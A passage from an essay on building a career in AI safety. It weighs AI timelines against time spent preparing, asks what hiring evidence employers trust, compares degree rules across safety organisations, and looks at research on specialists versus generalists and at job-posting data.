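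An official who has spent fifteen years in a trade ministry, knows how export controls work and has the trust of several ministers might become 5% more useful with another year of preparation. On the invented spread above, that year would have to raise output by about 11% to be worthwhile, or 16% if the three-year case counts triple. The official should therefore take an AI job now if they can get one, perhaps after a few weeks of the reading in the three-month plan. They also have more to lose by waiting than most people, because an election or a reorganisation could move the people who trust them.

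Todd similarly told 80,000 Hours that younger people should generally concentrate on the medium scenario, while people who are already established and can't add much career capital can focus on the fast one. Age is only a rough guide, though. A 45-year-old schoolteacher who wants to become a machine learning researcher may have as much to learn as the student, and a 22-year-old who has already published good safety research may have no reason to wait.

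### Spreading the bets

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of either short or long timelines. His median for the arrival of transformative AI was 2038, and he put an 80% chance on it arriving between 3 and 100 years after he wrote. He used "transformative" to mean AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that was doubling the pace of scientific progress.

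Even Kokotajlo's forecast at that time was widely spread. It implied a 28% chance of top-expert-level AI during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates much earlier, but the argument for taking the whole range seriously doesn't depend on any particular forecast.

Ord thought that a wide spread of possible AI timelines makes long projects look better than people in AI safety assume. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he put the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so a book would keep about 80% of its expected value. He had previously felt it was too late to write another one. The same reasoning applies to a doctorate or a major career change, which he also lists as taking several years to pay off. He guessed that if someone's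 best option before considering timelines takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after considering them. In the other half of cases, a quicker option is better, partly because AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later.

Anyone who accepts the November forecasts would discount the value of a book much more. If the chance of being too late were 60%, the book would keep only 40% of its value, so it would have to be two and a half times as good as a project that has immediate results. Ord kept his median in an interview recorded on 2 July. Wiblin (2026) reports that Ord could not rule out transformative AI within nine months but thought it could easily be more than a decade away. One of Ord's reasons was that even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate, with no experience of how a particular company or ministry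 works. He thought it might take the system from six months to 20 years to gain senior-level competence, depending on the job.

Ord told Wiblin that he opposed blanket advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. He compared the situation to a town beside a volcano that might erupt next year or in ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts soon, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which would take years. Ord would have some people specialise in work for AI arriving early and others in work for AI arriving late, so that the field covers the range of timelines even though each person bets on one.

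He thought governments were paying far too little attention to the possibility that AI would arrive soon, but that people already working on AI risk might be focusing on it too much, though he admitted he couldn't see everything the field was doing. One researcher who replied to the essay disagreed and thought most people should focus on short timelines. This researcher saw a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and argued that work aimed at an early arrival would usually still be useful if AI came late, while work aimed at a late arrival would be much less useful if it came early.

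That argument is convincing for somebody choosing between two research projects, but weaker for somebody choosing between a junior job and two years of training, because a new graduate may contribute little if advanced AI arrives early, whichever they choose. Its strength also depends on the job. A graduate who builds tests for deceptive models under a good supervisor gains skills they can use in 2035, but one who spends two years responding to each week's AI news may not.

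Ord expects the world to change so much by 2035 that plans built around present conditions will lose much of their value. The balance of power and the leading AI companies could be different, and the public might have strong feelings about AI after losing jobs to it. He advises people with longer horizons to spend less time following daily AI news and to avoid compromising their values to please whoever is currently in charge. For somebody who starts five years of preparation now, this favours knowledge that will stay useful after a change of government. Someone who befriends the present staff of the AI testing centre may find those friendships worth little five years later, but will still be able to use statistics or an understanding of how a regulator defends a rule in court.

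## What employers treat as evidence of ability

Preparation helps someone get a job only if the employer can tell that it worked. A candidate who has spent two years learning to train models may have much the same résumé as one who has only learned to talk about it. Employers therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake.

### Why a degree can reveal ability

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer pays before knowing what the new hire can do and may need months to find out. Until then, employers must judge by what they can observe, such as education and previous jobs. Spence called the observable things that applicants can change "signals". He argued that a signal separates strong candidates from weak ones only if it costs the strong ones less, counting time and misery as well as money.

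His example has two kinds of worker. The weaker kind is worth 1 to an employer and the stronger kind is worth 2. Education up to level y costs a weaker worker y and a stronger one y/2, and it doesn't make either of them any better at the job. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached some level y* and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker who gets the degree ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1. A stronger worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. The degree therefore sorts workers perfectly whenever

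1 < y* < 2

At y* = 1.5, a stronger worker nets 1.25 by getting the degree, while a weaker one would net only 0.5 and so doesn't get it. If the degree cost them both the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

This kind of sorting can leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are stronger, half are weaker, and nobody gets a degree, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. When the stronger workers get degrees, they net 1.25 and the weaker ones get 1.

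Real degrees also teach people things, as Gleave argues about PhDs and research taste. But the model explains why a degree can impress an employer who doesn't care what the applicant studied. It also suggests that an employer with a better way of judging people will have little use for degrees.

### Why a trusted reference counts most

AI safety employers told MATS Research in interviews in late 2025 that the best evidence about a candidate comes from having worked with them, or from a calibrated reference by a trusted colleague who has. Hiring managers considered this far more informative than credentials, job interviews or even publications.

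John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews and wrote up the results. MATS Research used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included frontier companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Teichman rarely says how many people held a particular view.

The interviewees relied on references because few experienced people are free to supervise newcomers. If an organisation has five senior researchers and each can supervise three juniors properly, it can take on only fifteen juniors, however much money it raises. A new hire who needs constant help takes supervision time away from others. Managers therefore prefer people who need little supervision, and the safest way to identify them is to ask someone who has supervised them.

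An ordinary academic reference doesn't help an employer much. One complaint was that every professor calls their students brilliant. If one applicant in five can work independently, praise from a professor who praises everybody leaves the employer's estimate that a given applicant can do so at 20%. A recommendation from a mentor who recommends 80% of the people who can, and only 10% of those who can't, raises it to about 67%. But the employer has to know how sparingly the mentor recommends people, so a glowing letter from a stranger is much weaker evidence.

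Employers value fellowships because they produce references, but some organisations thought three months was often too short to judge a fellow. Some fellows do excellent work only because a mentor watches them closely. Other organisations wanted to shorten the trial to four weeks to assess four or five times as many people. MATS Research suggested that every fellow leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

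MATS Research stands to benefit from this finding, because its fellowship supplies the references that employers say they want. Its claim that supervisors are scarce is easier to believe, because a training organisation has little reason to advertise that its graduates will struggle to find managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that research managers, who supervise other people's projects, are especially hard to find, and that a great research manager need not be a great researcher. An experienced manager from another technical field could help relieve the shortage.

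Some disappointed applicants see the shortage as a choice. One argued that if the work were urgent, organisations would hire promising people and train them, as technology companies did during the pandemic. This is a fair challenge to organisations with spare money but few middle managers. However, someone has to do the training, and a nonprofit with five senior researchers can't borrow managers from another department as a large company can.

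### Publishing, experience and motivation

In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI for advice to job hunters. They strongly emphasised doing work in public, including blog posts, videos, software and useful things built with AI. Public work shows employers that a person can do the job and is energetic and reasonable. The leaders also recommended start-ups several times as places to learn operations and engineering and get used to moving fast.

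Employers asked for fairly little outside technical research. Several thought one to three years of relevant experience and a short course or fellowship could be enough. Mandarin speakers and good chiefs of staff were among the hardest people to find.

80,000 Hours reported the results in a newsletter that didn't include the wording of the questions, the number of people it had approached or how many gave each answer. The leaders were also advising job hunters, which is easier than choosing between them, and a leader who believes two years' experience is enough can still hire the applicant with eight.

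The emphasis on publishing fits the MATS findings if public work mainly gets applicants the employer doesn't know onto a shortlist, and references help the employer choose among the people on it. A researcher who likes a post may also offer its writer a small project, which can lead to a reference.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, describes a higher standard in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* (2026). It spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications, who wanted people who could lead work independently from the start and cared deeply about AI risk. Few people have spent five years in AI safety, so the managers looked for excellent work on similar projects elsewhere, whether over a long career or in a few impressive projects.

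BlueDot's example engineer can turn vague requirements into a working system and help a junior colleague fix a difficult bug. Its example policy lead has worked directly with government and knows how to get a memo to the right person. These profiles combine what several employers wanted, so a real post may not require everything in them. They also mostly describe leaders, which probably explains why BlueDot's standard is higher than the one in the 80,000 Hours survey.

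BlueDot says that safety organisations regard its free 30-hour course as a strong sign of motivation. By Spence's test, finishing the course is weak evidence of ability, because most capable people can do it. It could be evidence of interest, since thirty hours of reading about AI risk is harder for someone who finds the subject dull, but plenty of bored people would do it for a well-paid job. BlueDot is promoting its own product, though the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey recommended its courses more often than any other programme.

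The employers care about motivation partly for practical reasons. BlueDot says they are mostly small organisations that can't match the salaries of large technology companies and want staff who won't leave for more money. However, METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies.

### Where a degree matters

The American government has the strictest rules on degrees. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, has advertised an AI post that required a degree in mathematics, statistics, computer science, data science or a directly related field. Applicants without one needed 30 semester hours of relevant courses, about a quarter of an American bachelor's degree, plus more education or experience. All applicants also needed a year of specialised experience. NIST said it would read only the first two pages of a résumé.

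CAISI, the government's AI testing centre within NIST, follows similar rules. It listed a bachelor's degree as a basic requirement for a post assessing the hacking abilities of AI models, even though NIST had declared a severe shortage of candidates. For another post, it accepted a PhD or three years of graduate study in place of experience. The first check could therefore exclude a brilliant self-taught researcher without a degree but let through a PhD student with no job experience.

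Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work under different rules. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 advertisement for a team that studies whether tests of AI models are reliable, lists no degree requirement. It calls for a record of good work, which can be papers, blog posts or other public contributions. Training through MATS or a similar programme helps but isn't essential. UK AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* doesn't list a degree either, but applicants need hands-on experience with biological AI models and must obtain two levels of security clearance, the higher of which typically requires about ten years' residence in Britain. Since the two governments need similar people, the American degree rules probably come more from the civil service than from what the work requires.

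Other research employers treat a PhD as helpful. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has asked for a PhD or equivalent professional experience. Anthropic says on its hiring page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half its technical staff have PhDs, about half had no machine learning experience before they joined, and many never went to college. It tells applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé.

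Half is a very high share, since few people who can program have a doctorate. Anthropic may prefer people with PhDs, or doctoral students may be more likely to do the kind of research it wants. Either way, a PhD is common among the people it hires but not required.

Employers hiring engineers care least about degrees. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether AI models scheme against their users, says in *Evaluations Engineer* (2025) that it requires no formal background or industry experience and welcomes self-taught candidates. METR (2026) lists no degree requirement for an engineer to run its cloud systems, a job that pays up to $428,581. But it does require at least eight years of professional experience, so an employer that doesn't require a degree isn't necessarily open to beginners.

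Think tanks have published less about how they hire, but BlueDot's policy profile suggests that they value government experience, contacts and clear memos more than a particular degree. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that some government posts require a degree in policy or law, so anyone hoping to move between a think tank and government has more reason to get one.

In operations, the evidence employers look for depends on the job. According to the same review, organisations can hire finance and legal staff from outside AI safety, and ordinary professional qualifications are likely to help in those roles. For programme management or recruitment, they usually want someone who already understands the field. Impressive CVs can also mislead employers. At one organisation, candidates with strong operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious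 background excelled.

### What predicts good work

Psychologists usually measure how well a hiring method predicts performance by the correlation between candidates' scores and how well the same people do the job, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined the standard estimates in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and concluded that many were too high.

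The error came from a correction. Employers reject low scorers, so a study of only the people they hired covers a narrow range of scores and makes a test look less useful than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. But Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that researchers had taken large adjustments from studies that followed applicants and applied them to studies of existing staff, which made up about 80% of the total. Most employers in those studies had not used the test to hire people, so the range of scores was hardly any narrower than among applicants.

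The table compares the 1998 estimates with the revised ones. The last column converts the revised correlation into the chance that the higher-scoring of two random candidates is the better worker, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance of picking the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
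| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, the employer asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. In a work sample, candidates do part of the job. Studies from this century put the correlation between mental ability test scores and job performance at 0.23, lower than earlier estimates.

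Methods close to the job do best, but no method is very reliable on its own. Results also vary widely around the averages. Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the figure for structured interviews as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24, because employers differ greatly in how carefully they design and run interviews. Combining methods helps, and combinations averaged 0.47.

Critics reply that existing staff can have an unusually narrow range of scores too. Sackett and colleagues accept this but think it matters only if an employer chose its staff using something very similar to the test and hired no more than about one applicant in ten. They think this is implausible for most of the studies. AI safety employers are often that selective, so the figures may understate how useful tests are for them. The studies also cover ordinary jobs and measure overall performance, which may have little to do with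 finding a new idea in AI safety.

Some AI safety hiring matches this evidence well. Apollo Research uses a take-home test of about two and a half hours and technical interviews closely related to the job, with no general coding puzzles. Apollo suggests that candidates prepare by running existing model tests and comparing the results. METR says in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* that it evaluates candidates primarily through work tests, usually followed by an in-person trial that typically lasts about two days.

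Employers depart most clearly from the evidence when they rely on years of experience, which hardly predict performance. METR's eight-year minimum may still be sensible, because the studies mostly compare people already doing a job and don't show that a beginner could run a large cloud system. But ranking qualified applicants by years of experience is little better than ranking them at random.

Anthropic describes its interviews for non-technical jobs as conversational. They probably predict job performance less well than structured interviews would if each interviewer asks whatever comes to mind, but a conversation can still follow a fixed set of questions. UK AISI's *Careers* similarly tells non-technical candidates that they needn't answer in a rigid format. Its interviews can still be structured, because structure comes from the questions and the scoring.

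The revised ranking doesn't include references or degrees, so it neither supports nor undermines the strongest preference in the MATS interviews. A mentor who has watched someone work for three months has in effect seen a very long work sample, so there is good reason to expect their judgement to be useful. But mentors may also favour people they like, and nobody seems to have checked how well their recommendations predict performance in AI safety jobs.

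### Whether employers hire as they say

Most of this evidence is what employers say they want, and people often describe their own decisions inaccurately. A manager who claims to value independent work may still be swayed by a degree from MIT. Job advertisements are somewhat better evidence because a formal requirement can rule people out, but an employer that doesn't require a degree can still hire someone with a PhD every time.

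Anthropic's staff numbers show that people without PhDs get technical jobs there. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that, according to MATS, 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. This is consistent with fellowships helping people get hired, but many of the best-known ones accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so some of their alumni would have found jobs anyway.

A better test would compare applicants who got jobs with those who didn't, as Linos and colleagues did for American public-service fellowships. No AI safety employer seems to have published such a comparison, but candidates can learn something from the CVs of people an organisation has hired in the past two years, which are often public.

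### Public work that AI could have produced

The advice to publish has become harder to follow, because AI can now write a competent policy memo or replicate a paper. In Spence's example, suppose AI cuts the cost of producing a given amount of work by nine-tenths for both kinds of worker. At the old threshold of 1.5, the weaker worker now bears a cost of only 0.15 to gain 1, so both kinds do the work and employers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Employers would have to demand ten times as much, between 10 and 20 units, to distinguish them again. If AI made the cost the same for both, no amount of work would distinguish them.

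Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) reports that language models have made writing skills harder to assess. The funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is designing tests that require judgement in complex situations and is trying out video. Some applicants have also sent recruiters CVs tailored suspiciously well to the job, then been unable to discuss the experience they listed.

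A project built with AI can still help a candidate who can explain it, because employers aren't looking for people who avoid AI. UK AISI, for example, requires candidates for its research jobs to be able to supervise AI agents and check their work. Work that other people use is also harder to fake. Luca's AI safety job platform gave 80,000 Hours better evidence of ability than an essay about job platforms would have, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

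### Insiders and outsiders

Relying on references favours people who already know someone in the field. A student in London whose housemate works at Apollo Research has a much better chance of getting a known researcher to look at their work than an equally good student in Lagos. Fellowships only partly solve this, because they are hard to get into.

Spence pointed out in a footnote that if some people stay out of a job market, employers get no evidence that their low opinion of those people is wrong. One public-health worker with more than twenty years' experience, mostly in government, has heard several people in AI safety say that former government employees are too rigid. An organisation that believes this and never hires any of them may never find out if it is wrong.

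Screening for commitment can also put outsiders at a disadvantage. In 2026, five people involved in AI safety hiring described questions about values where doing well depended on which events candidates had attended and whether they knew the right vocabulary. An outsider who cares just as much about AI risk can fail them.

Work tests are the best answer to this objection. At Coefficient Giving, applicants who pass the initial screening usually take a paid test before any interview, and staff grade it without knowing who wrote it. It checks references only near the end and lists educational requirements only when the job strictly needs them. One staff member says that many people there, including the staff member, got their jobs simply by applying through the website. METR also pays for its work tests and trials.

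Anonymous grading removes only some of the advantage. Coefficient Giving's staff read applications before anyone takes a test, and later tests and interviews may not be anonymous. The organization also pays $5,000 to anyone who refers a person it hires, which gives people with large networks a reason to recommend their friends. Because a test can take a candidate five hours and grading a full round can take staff a week, a small nonprofit without a recruiter may find it much easier to ask a friend whom to hire.

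Even so, someone without contacts should probably apply first to employers that test people early, because those employers will judge their work before asking who they know. Sackett and colleagues note that people can improve at work samples and knowledge tests through study and practice, while mental ability and personality are much harder to improve. Coefficient Giving recommends waiting about a year before reapplying for the same job, and Anthropic asks for twelve months unless a candidate's skills or experience have materially changed, so someone two months from finishing a relevant project may do better to finish it before applying.

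## Breadth or depth

Work tests and references help employers check whether a candidate can do a particular job well, so people who are still preparing have to decide how many skills to develop. A specialist has deep ability in one area, such as training language models or the law on chip exports. A generalist is competent in several areas and combines them, for example by understanding a machine learning paper, explaining it to a minister and managing the budget of the team that wrote it.

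### Why depth might pay

The economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, people must study for longer before they can add to it, or choose a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. According to a summary in *The prominent and heterogeneous gender disparities in scientific novelty* (2024), inventors have been getting their first patents later in life, and research teams have been growing. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) reports that nearly 18% of lead researchers on American medical grants were 36 or younger in 1980, but only about 3% were by 2010. Longer training probably explains only part of that fall, since tougher competition for grants would have the same effect.

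AI safety is too young to have built up much of this burden, but it draws on older subjects. Someone who wants to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model, for example, has decades of computer security research to learn.

Deep knowledge also helps people see what kind of problem they have. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) describes research in which expert physicists sorted problems by the physical principle involved, while novices sorted them by details in the question. An engineer who has trained many models may similarly recognise that two odd results have the same cause.

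Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the MATS fellowship, told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that in fields like AI most of the impact comes from relatively few people. If he is right, one outstanding interpretability researcher may achieve more than several people who are fairly good at both interpretability and policy. But a broad education may have helped that researcher become outstanding.

### Why breadth might pay

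Expertise can make people stick to a familiar method when a simpler one would work. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same method. He then gave them puzzles that the old method still solved but that also had a much simpler solution. Nobody who had done the whole series found the simpler solution unless Luchins had warned them to be careful, and over 60% of those he warned found it.

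A specialism can also lose its value. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so an engineer who spent five years learning to write it quickly by hand has lost much of that advantage.

Combinations of skills are valuable partly because they are rare. Suppose a ministry needs an adviser on testing AI models. One applicant in ten knows enough machine learning, and one in ten knows enough about government. If the two skills are unrelated, only one applicant in a hundred has both. Jeffrey Ding, who translated Chinese writing about AI, didn't have to be the best at either translation or AI. However, a rare combination only helps if somebody needs it, which is unlikely for a combination like neuroscience and oboe playing.

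### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Teodoridis and colleagues used the end of the Soviet Union to compare specialists with generalists. The Soviet government had kept its mathematicians' work largely hidden from foreigners. When the secrecy ended, around 1990, mathematicians elsewhere suddenly had many new results to use. Knowledge advanced much more in subfields where the Soviets had been much stronger, such as integral equations, than in others.

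The researchers followed 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union between 1980 and 2000. They counted people as specialists if all their papers before the Soviet collapse were in a single one of 33 subfields, and as generalists if their papers were among the 10% most widely spread across subfields. They left out everyone in between, and weighted each paper by how often others cited it.

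The table combines their estimates for the years after the collapse, adjusted for each group's earlier output. It sets generalists in the slower subfields at 100.

| | Slower subfields | Subfields that sped up |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

Specialists produced 22% less than generalists in slow-moving subfields of mathematics and about 43% more than generalists in subfields that sped up. In the faster subfields, specialists also became more popular as collaborators, while generalists lost collaborators. The pattern held among mathematicians in Japan, where there was no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition from new arrivals doesn't explain it.

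The study is convincing because the mathematicians had already specialised or stayed general before anyone expected the collapse. Because AI is changing quickly, the result seems to favour specialists in AI safety, with two limits. First, the generalists were all theoretical mathematicians. Their nearest equivalent is a researcher who works on both interpretability and evaluations, so the study offers little evidence on combining research with policy or management. Second, the specialists did well because the new results added to what they already knew. When a new kind of model makes an old method useless, the people who know that method best may lose the most.

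### Business graduates who specialised

*The Specialist Discount* (Merluzzi and Phillips, 2016) studied people who graduated from a top American business school in 2008 and 2009. A 2014 draft of the paper counted graduates as focused on investment banking if they had worked in finance before business school, concentrated on it there, joined the banking club, done a banking internship and accepted a banking job. About 60% of those who went into banking met this definition.

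The focused graduates were less than half as likely as similar classmates to get more than one job offer. Their starting bonuses were over $20,000 lower, when the median bonus in banking was $60,000. The full analysis covered 378 of the school's 1,103 graduates, and Merluzzi and Phillips later changed how they measured focus. The direction of the result therefore matters more than the exact figures.

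They expected a penalty like this where employers screen candidates rigorously, candidates choose their own experience, and specialists are common. An employer who already knows that everyone can do the work has little reason to pay more for another finance specialist. Merluzzi told Miester, in *For MBAs, it pays to be well-rounded*, that the penalty was "just basic supply and demand".

AI safety meets the first two conditions fairly well, since employers use work tests and trusted references, and candidates choose their own projects. Whether it meets the third depends on the job. Fellowships train far more people for research than for other work, so a fellow with one interpretability project may look much like other applicants, while one who has also worked in information security may stand out.

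The study doesn't show that employers like people with no speciality. Merluzzi's example of a generalist, given in the World Economic Forum's *Generalists or specialists* (2016), worked in advertising, focused on finance at business school, interned at a consulting firm and then went into investment banking, so even this generalist had learned finance. Merluzzi and Phillips also mention research in which freelance programmers with a modest variety of past projects did better than complete specialists, but those with erratic records did worse than either.

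### The very best performers

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 adults in science, sport, music, chess and other professions, and compared the very best with those just below them.

The very best performers had usually tried more things and progressed more slowly at first. World-class athletes had played two other sports for an average of nine years while growing up. In a dataset of 45 German Nobel laureates in the sciences and 307 winners of Germany's top science award, the laureates had more experience in other fields and took longer to become full professors. Across the science studies, the difference in breadth was 0.58 standard deviations. If breadth follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen laureate would have the broader background about 66% of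 the time.

The review suggests several reasons. People who try different fields are more likely to find one that suits them, may become better learners, and run less risk of burning out or getting stuck in work they dislike. It also covers a study of "hot streaks", runs of unusually influential work by scientists, artists and film directors. These usually came after several years of work in other areas or styles, which is closer to what an adult changing careers might do than playing three sports as a child.

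Critics think this result may come partly from studying only elite performers. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the whole population, and that the correlation turns negative only because the researchers studied the elite.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone has an early score and an unrelated later score, each from 1 to 5, and researchers study only people whose two scores add up to at least 8. Someone with an early score of 3 needs a later score of 5 to be included, while someone with an early score of 5 needs only a 3. The correlation between the scores is zero in the population but −0.5 among the people studied.

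*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, raises the same problem with research on expertise in general. Güllich and colleagues argued that two other statistical explanations, restriction of range and regression to the mean, don't fit a link that turns negative. That doesn't answer Nivard, because selection can make a link negative. But if researchers chose people only by their adult results, selection would normally weaken a positive link without reversing it. Nivard's objection is strongest in fields where people need early success to stay long enough to be studied, which probably includes science.

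Even if the finding is right, it may not apply to most people choosing a career. In the same review, adults below the top level who practiced more in their own field tended to perform better, while practice in other fields made hardly any difference. A physics graduate who moves into AI safety also already has some breadth, so the review is no reason to add a third field before starting.

### What 3,654 job postings asked for

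None of these studies covers AI safety, but in 2026 a fieldbuilder analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings that had appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board's staff tag each posting with the main skills it requires. They tagged 43% of these postings with research, 24.4% with policy, 20.7% with software engineering, 19.2% with operations, 18.7% with information security and 14% with management.

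The analyst concluded that people who combine different skills were in strong demand. The most common pair of tags was research and policy, which appeared in 11.3% of postings. However, research is such a common tag that it would often appear beside others by chance. The last column below shows how many postings would have carried both tags if the tags were unrelated.

| Pair of skills | Postings with both | Expected by chance |
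|---|---|---|
| Research and policy | 414 | 383 |
| Research and software engineering | 362 | 326 |
| Software engineering and information security | 231 | 142 |
| Research and information security | 192 | 294 |
| Operations and management | 153 | 98 |
| Research and management | 148 | 220 |

Research and policy tags appear together only slightly more often than they would by chance. Employers more clearly want engineers who know security, and operations staff who can manage people. The staff who tag the postings mark only the main skills, so the real demand for combinations is probably somewhat higher than the tags indicate. Still, postings average 1.65 tags, so at least a third have only one.

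The mix varies by employer. Information security was the most common tag at frontier AI companies, appearing in 48.7% of 645 postings, ahead of software engineering and research. Nonprofits wanted outreach skills in 21% of theirs. The analyst thought training programmes neglect security, operations and outreach, which makes these skills attractive for newcomers to build.

Leadership jobs differ most from the rest. Of 349 postings with titles such as director, head or founder, 52.4% required management and only 8.6% required research. The most common pair of requirements was management and operations. The analyst concluded that turning researchers into leaders was probably the wrong approach, but the data don't establish this. The tags describe what a job mainly involves, and the person hired may well have started in research. The search may also have missed the titles of some people who lead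 research teams.

The data have other limits. They cover one board, whose staff choose which jobs to list. Employers fill some posts, especially senior ones, without advertising them. A job may appear twice, or one advertisement may cover several hires. Postings also don't show how many people applied, so competition may be fierce even for jobs with a common tag.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

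MATS sorts people in technical AI safety into three types. Iterators run experiments and develop ideas within an existing line of research. Connectors create new lines of research, often by bringing in ideas from other subjects. Amplifiers help other people do their work, for example by managing researchers or coordinating projects between organisations.

Haimes worried that the field was training too many iterators, and repeated a friend's comparison with training paralegals instead of lawyers. Iterators are specialists, but Kidd replied that a good one also needs strong research taste. When he was a quantum physicist, he worked within established theories but still came up with his own hypotheses and tested them.

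Connectors need more breadth. When Kidd asked Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research how he would produce more people like himself, Shlegeris said he would have them read game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology. But the researchers Kidd considers typical connectors told him they already had more ideas than people to carry them out, and Shlegeris mostly trains iterators at MATS.

Amplifiers are the closest to pure generalists. Kidd compares them to technical programme managers, who coordinate engineers' work and understand it without doing much of it themselves. He says they are the main hiring need at AI safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff, and almost as sought after as iterators at larger ones. This fits the leadership postings. Amplifiers need enough technical knowledge to read a paper and understand its aims, so they aren't just operations staff.

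Kidd also thinks technical skills are harder to pick up on the job than operations skills. Many amplifiers, including him, started in research and found they preferred working with people. Most of MATS's research managers have some academic experience, and some have been data scientists or product managers. So someone who hopes to become an amplifier may still benefit from learning a technical subject first.

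In MATS's interviews in late 2025, technical organisations most wanted iterators, but a majority expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over the routine work of running experiments. MATS Research later reported that frontier companies still wanted iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace iterators' skills within a few years. The companies were looking for people who were partly connectors, or for iterators with exceptional research taste.

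### What automation does to each strategy

A rough calculation shows why demand might shift this way. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 24 on writing and fixing code and 16 on choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 18.4 hours, and the researcher can do about 2.2 times as much in a week. Choosing experiments and interpreting results now take 87% of the time. Good judgement is therefore worth more than before, and a fast coder who lacks it has lost most of their advantage.

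In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi, Todd also expected judgement to become more valuable. He considered messy real-world decisions hard for AI to automate fully, and argued that engineers who review AI-written code were busier and more valuable than ever. This is his reading of the job market rather than a test of what models can do.

A person reviewing a model's work needs to know the subject well enough to notice when a competent-looking report has missed the point. A generalist who knows a little about ten subjects may miss such errors in all of them. But AI also makes it much easier to learn the basics of a new subject, which lightens the burden that Jones described. A policy analyst can ask a model to explain a training method instead of waiting for a technical colleague. That helps generalists work across fields, but it also makes basic knowledge less of an advantage, since everyone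 else can get it too.

In *Domain Experts are Essential for Creativity in the Algorithmic Age*, Lazar, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) found that experts produced 11% more creative solutions than novices when they used algorithms designed to bring up varied information, but did no better with standard search tools. Specialists may therefore have to learn to use AI to explore unfamiliar ideas as well as to find what they expect.

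Partial automation can also raise the value of a profession. Todd told Qureshi that radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and that their employment has grown even though AI is very good at recognising images. He expects many jobs to go through a period of higher productivity and pay, then decline once AI can do all of the work. He recommends "riding the wave" of whatever is most valuable at the time rather than looking for a permanently safe skill.

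People's advantage over AI in judgement may not last. AI has already solved famous problems in mathematics, so original thinking may not protect connectors for long. Someone who starts a doctorate now may not judge research better than the models in 2033. For the next year or two, though, people who can tell good work from bad should be in demand, and telling the difference usually takes depth.

### One deep skill and a working knowledge of others

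Many people compromise by becoming very good at one thing and learning enough about a few others to work with specialists in them. The reasoning is that the first hours spent on a subject teach the most. Suppose skill grows with the square root of practice, so that doubling one's skill takes four times as much practice. Someone who spends 200 of their 2,000 hours on a second subject would then be only about 5% less skilled in the main one than if they had given it all 2,000. They would also reach about 32% of the skill in the second subject that 2,000 hours would have brought.

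Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a 5% loss matters. If the field has three senior posts and the loss moves someone from third place to sixth, they could miss out on the job. But if fifty organisations need competent engineers, the loss will hardly matter, and the second subject may get the engineer hired.

Among the mathematicians, specialists did best where knowledge moved fast, but this plan is much closer to specialising than to being a generalist as the study defined it. To count as a generalist, a mathematician had to spread their work about as widely as someone who divides their papers evenly between two subfields. That even split scores 0.29 on the index that Teodoridis and colleagues used, where a complete specialist scores 0. A mathematician with nine papers in one subfield and one in another would score only 0.09. The plan is probably only a small disadvantage in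 a fast-moving field, though the main comparison left out mathematicians who fell between the two groups.

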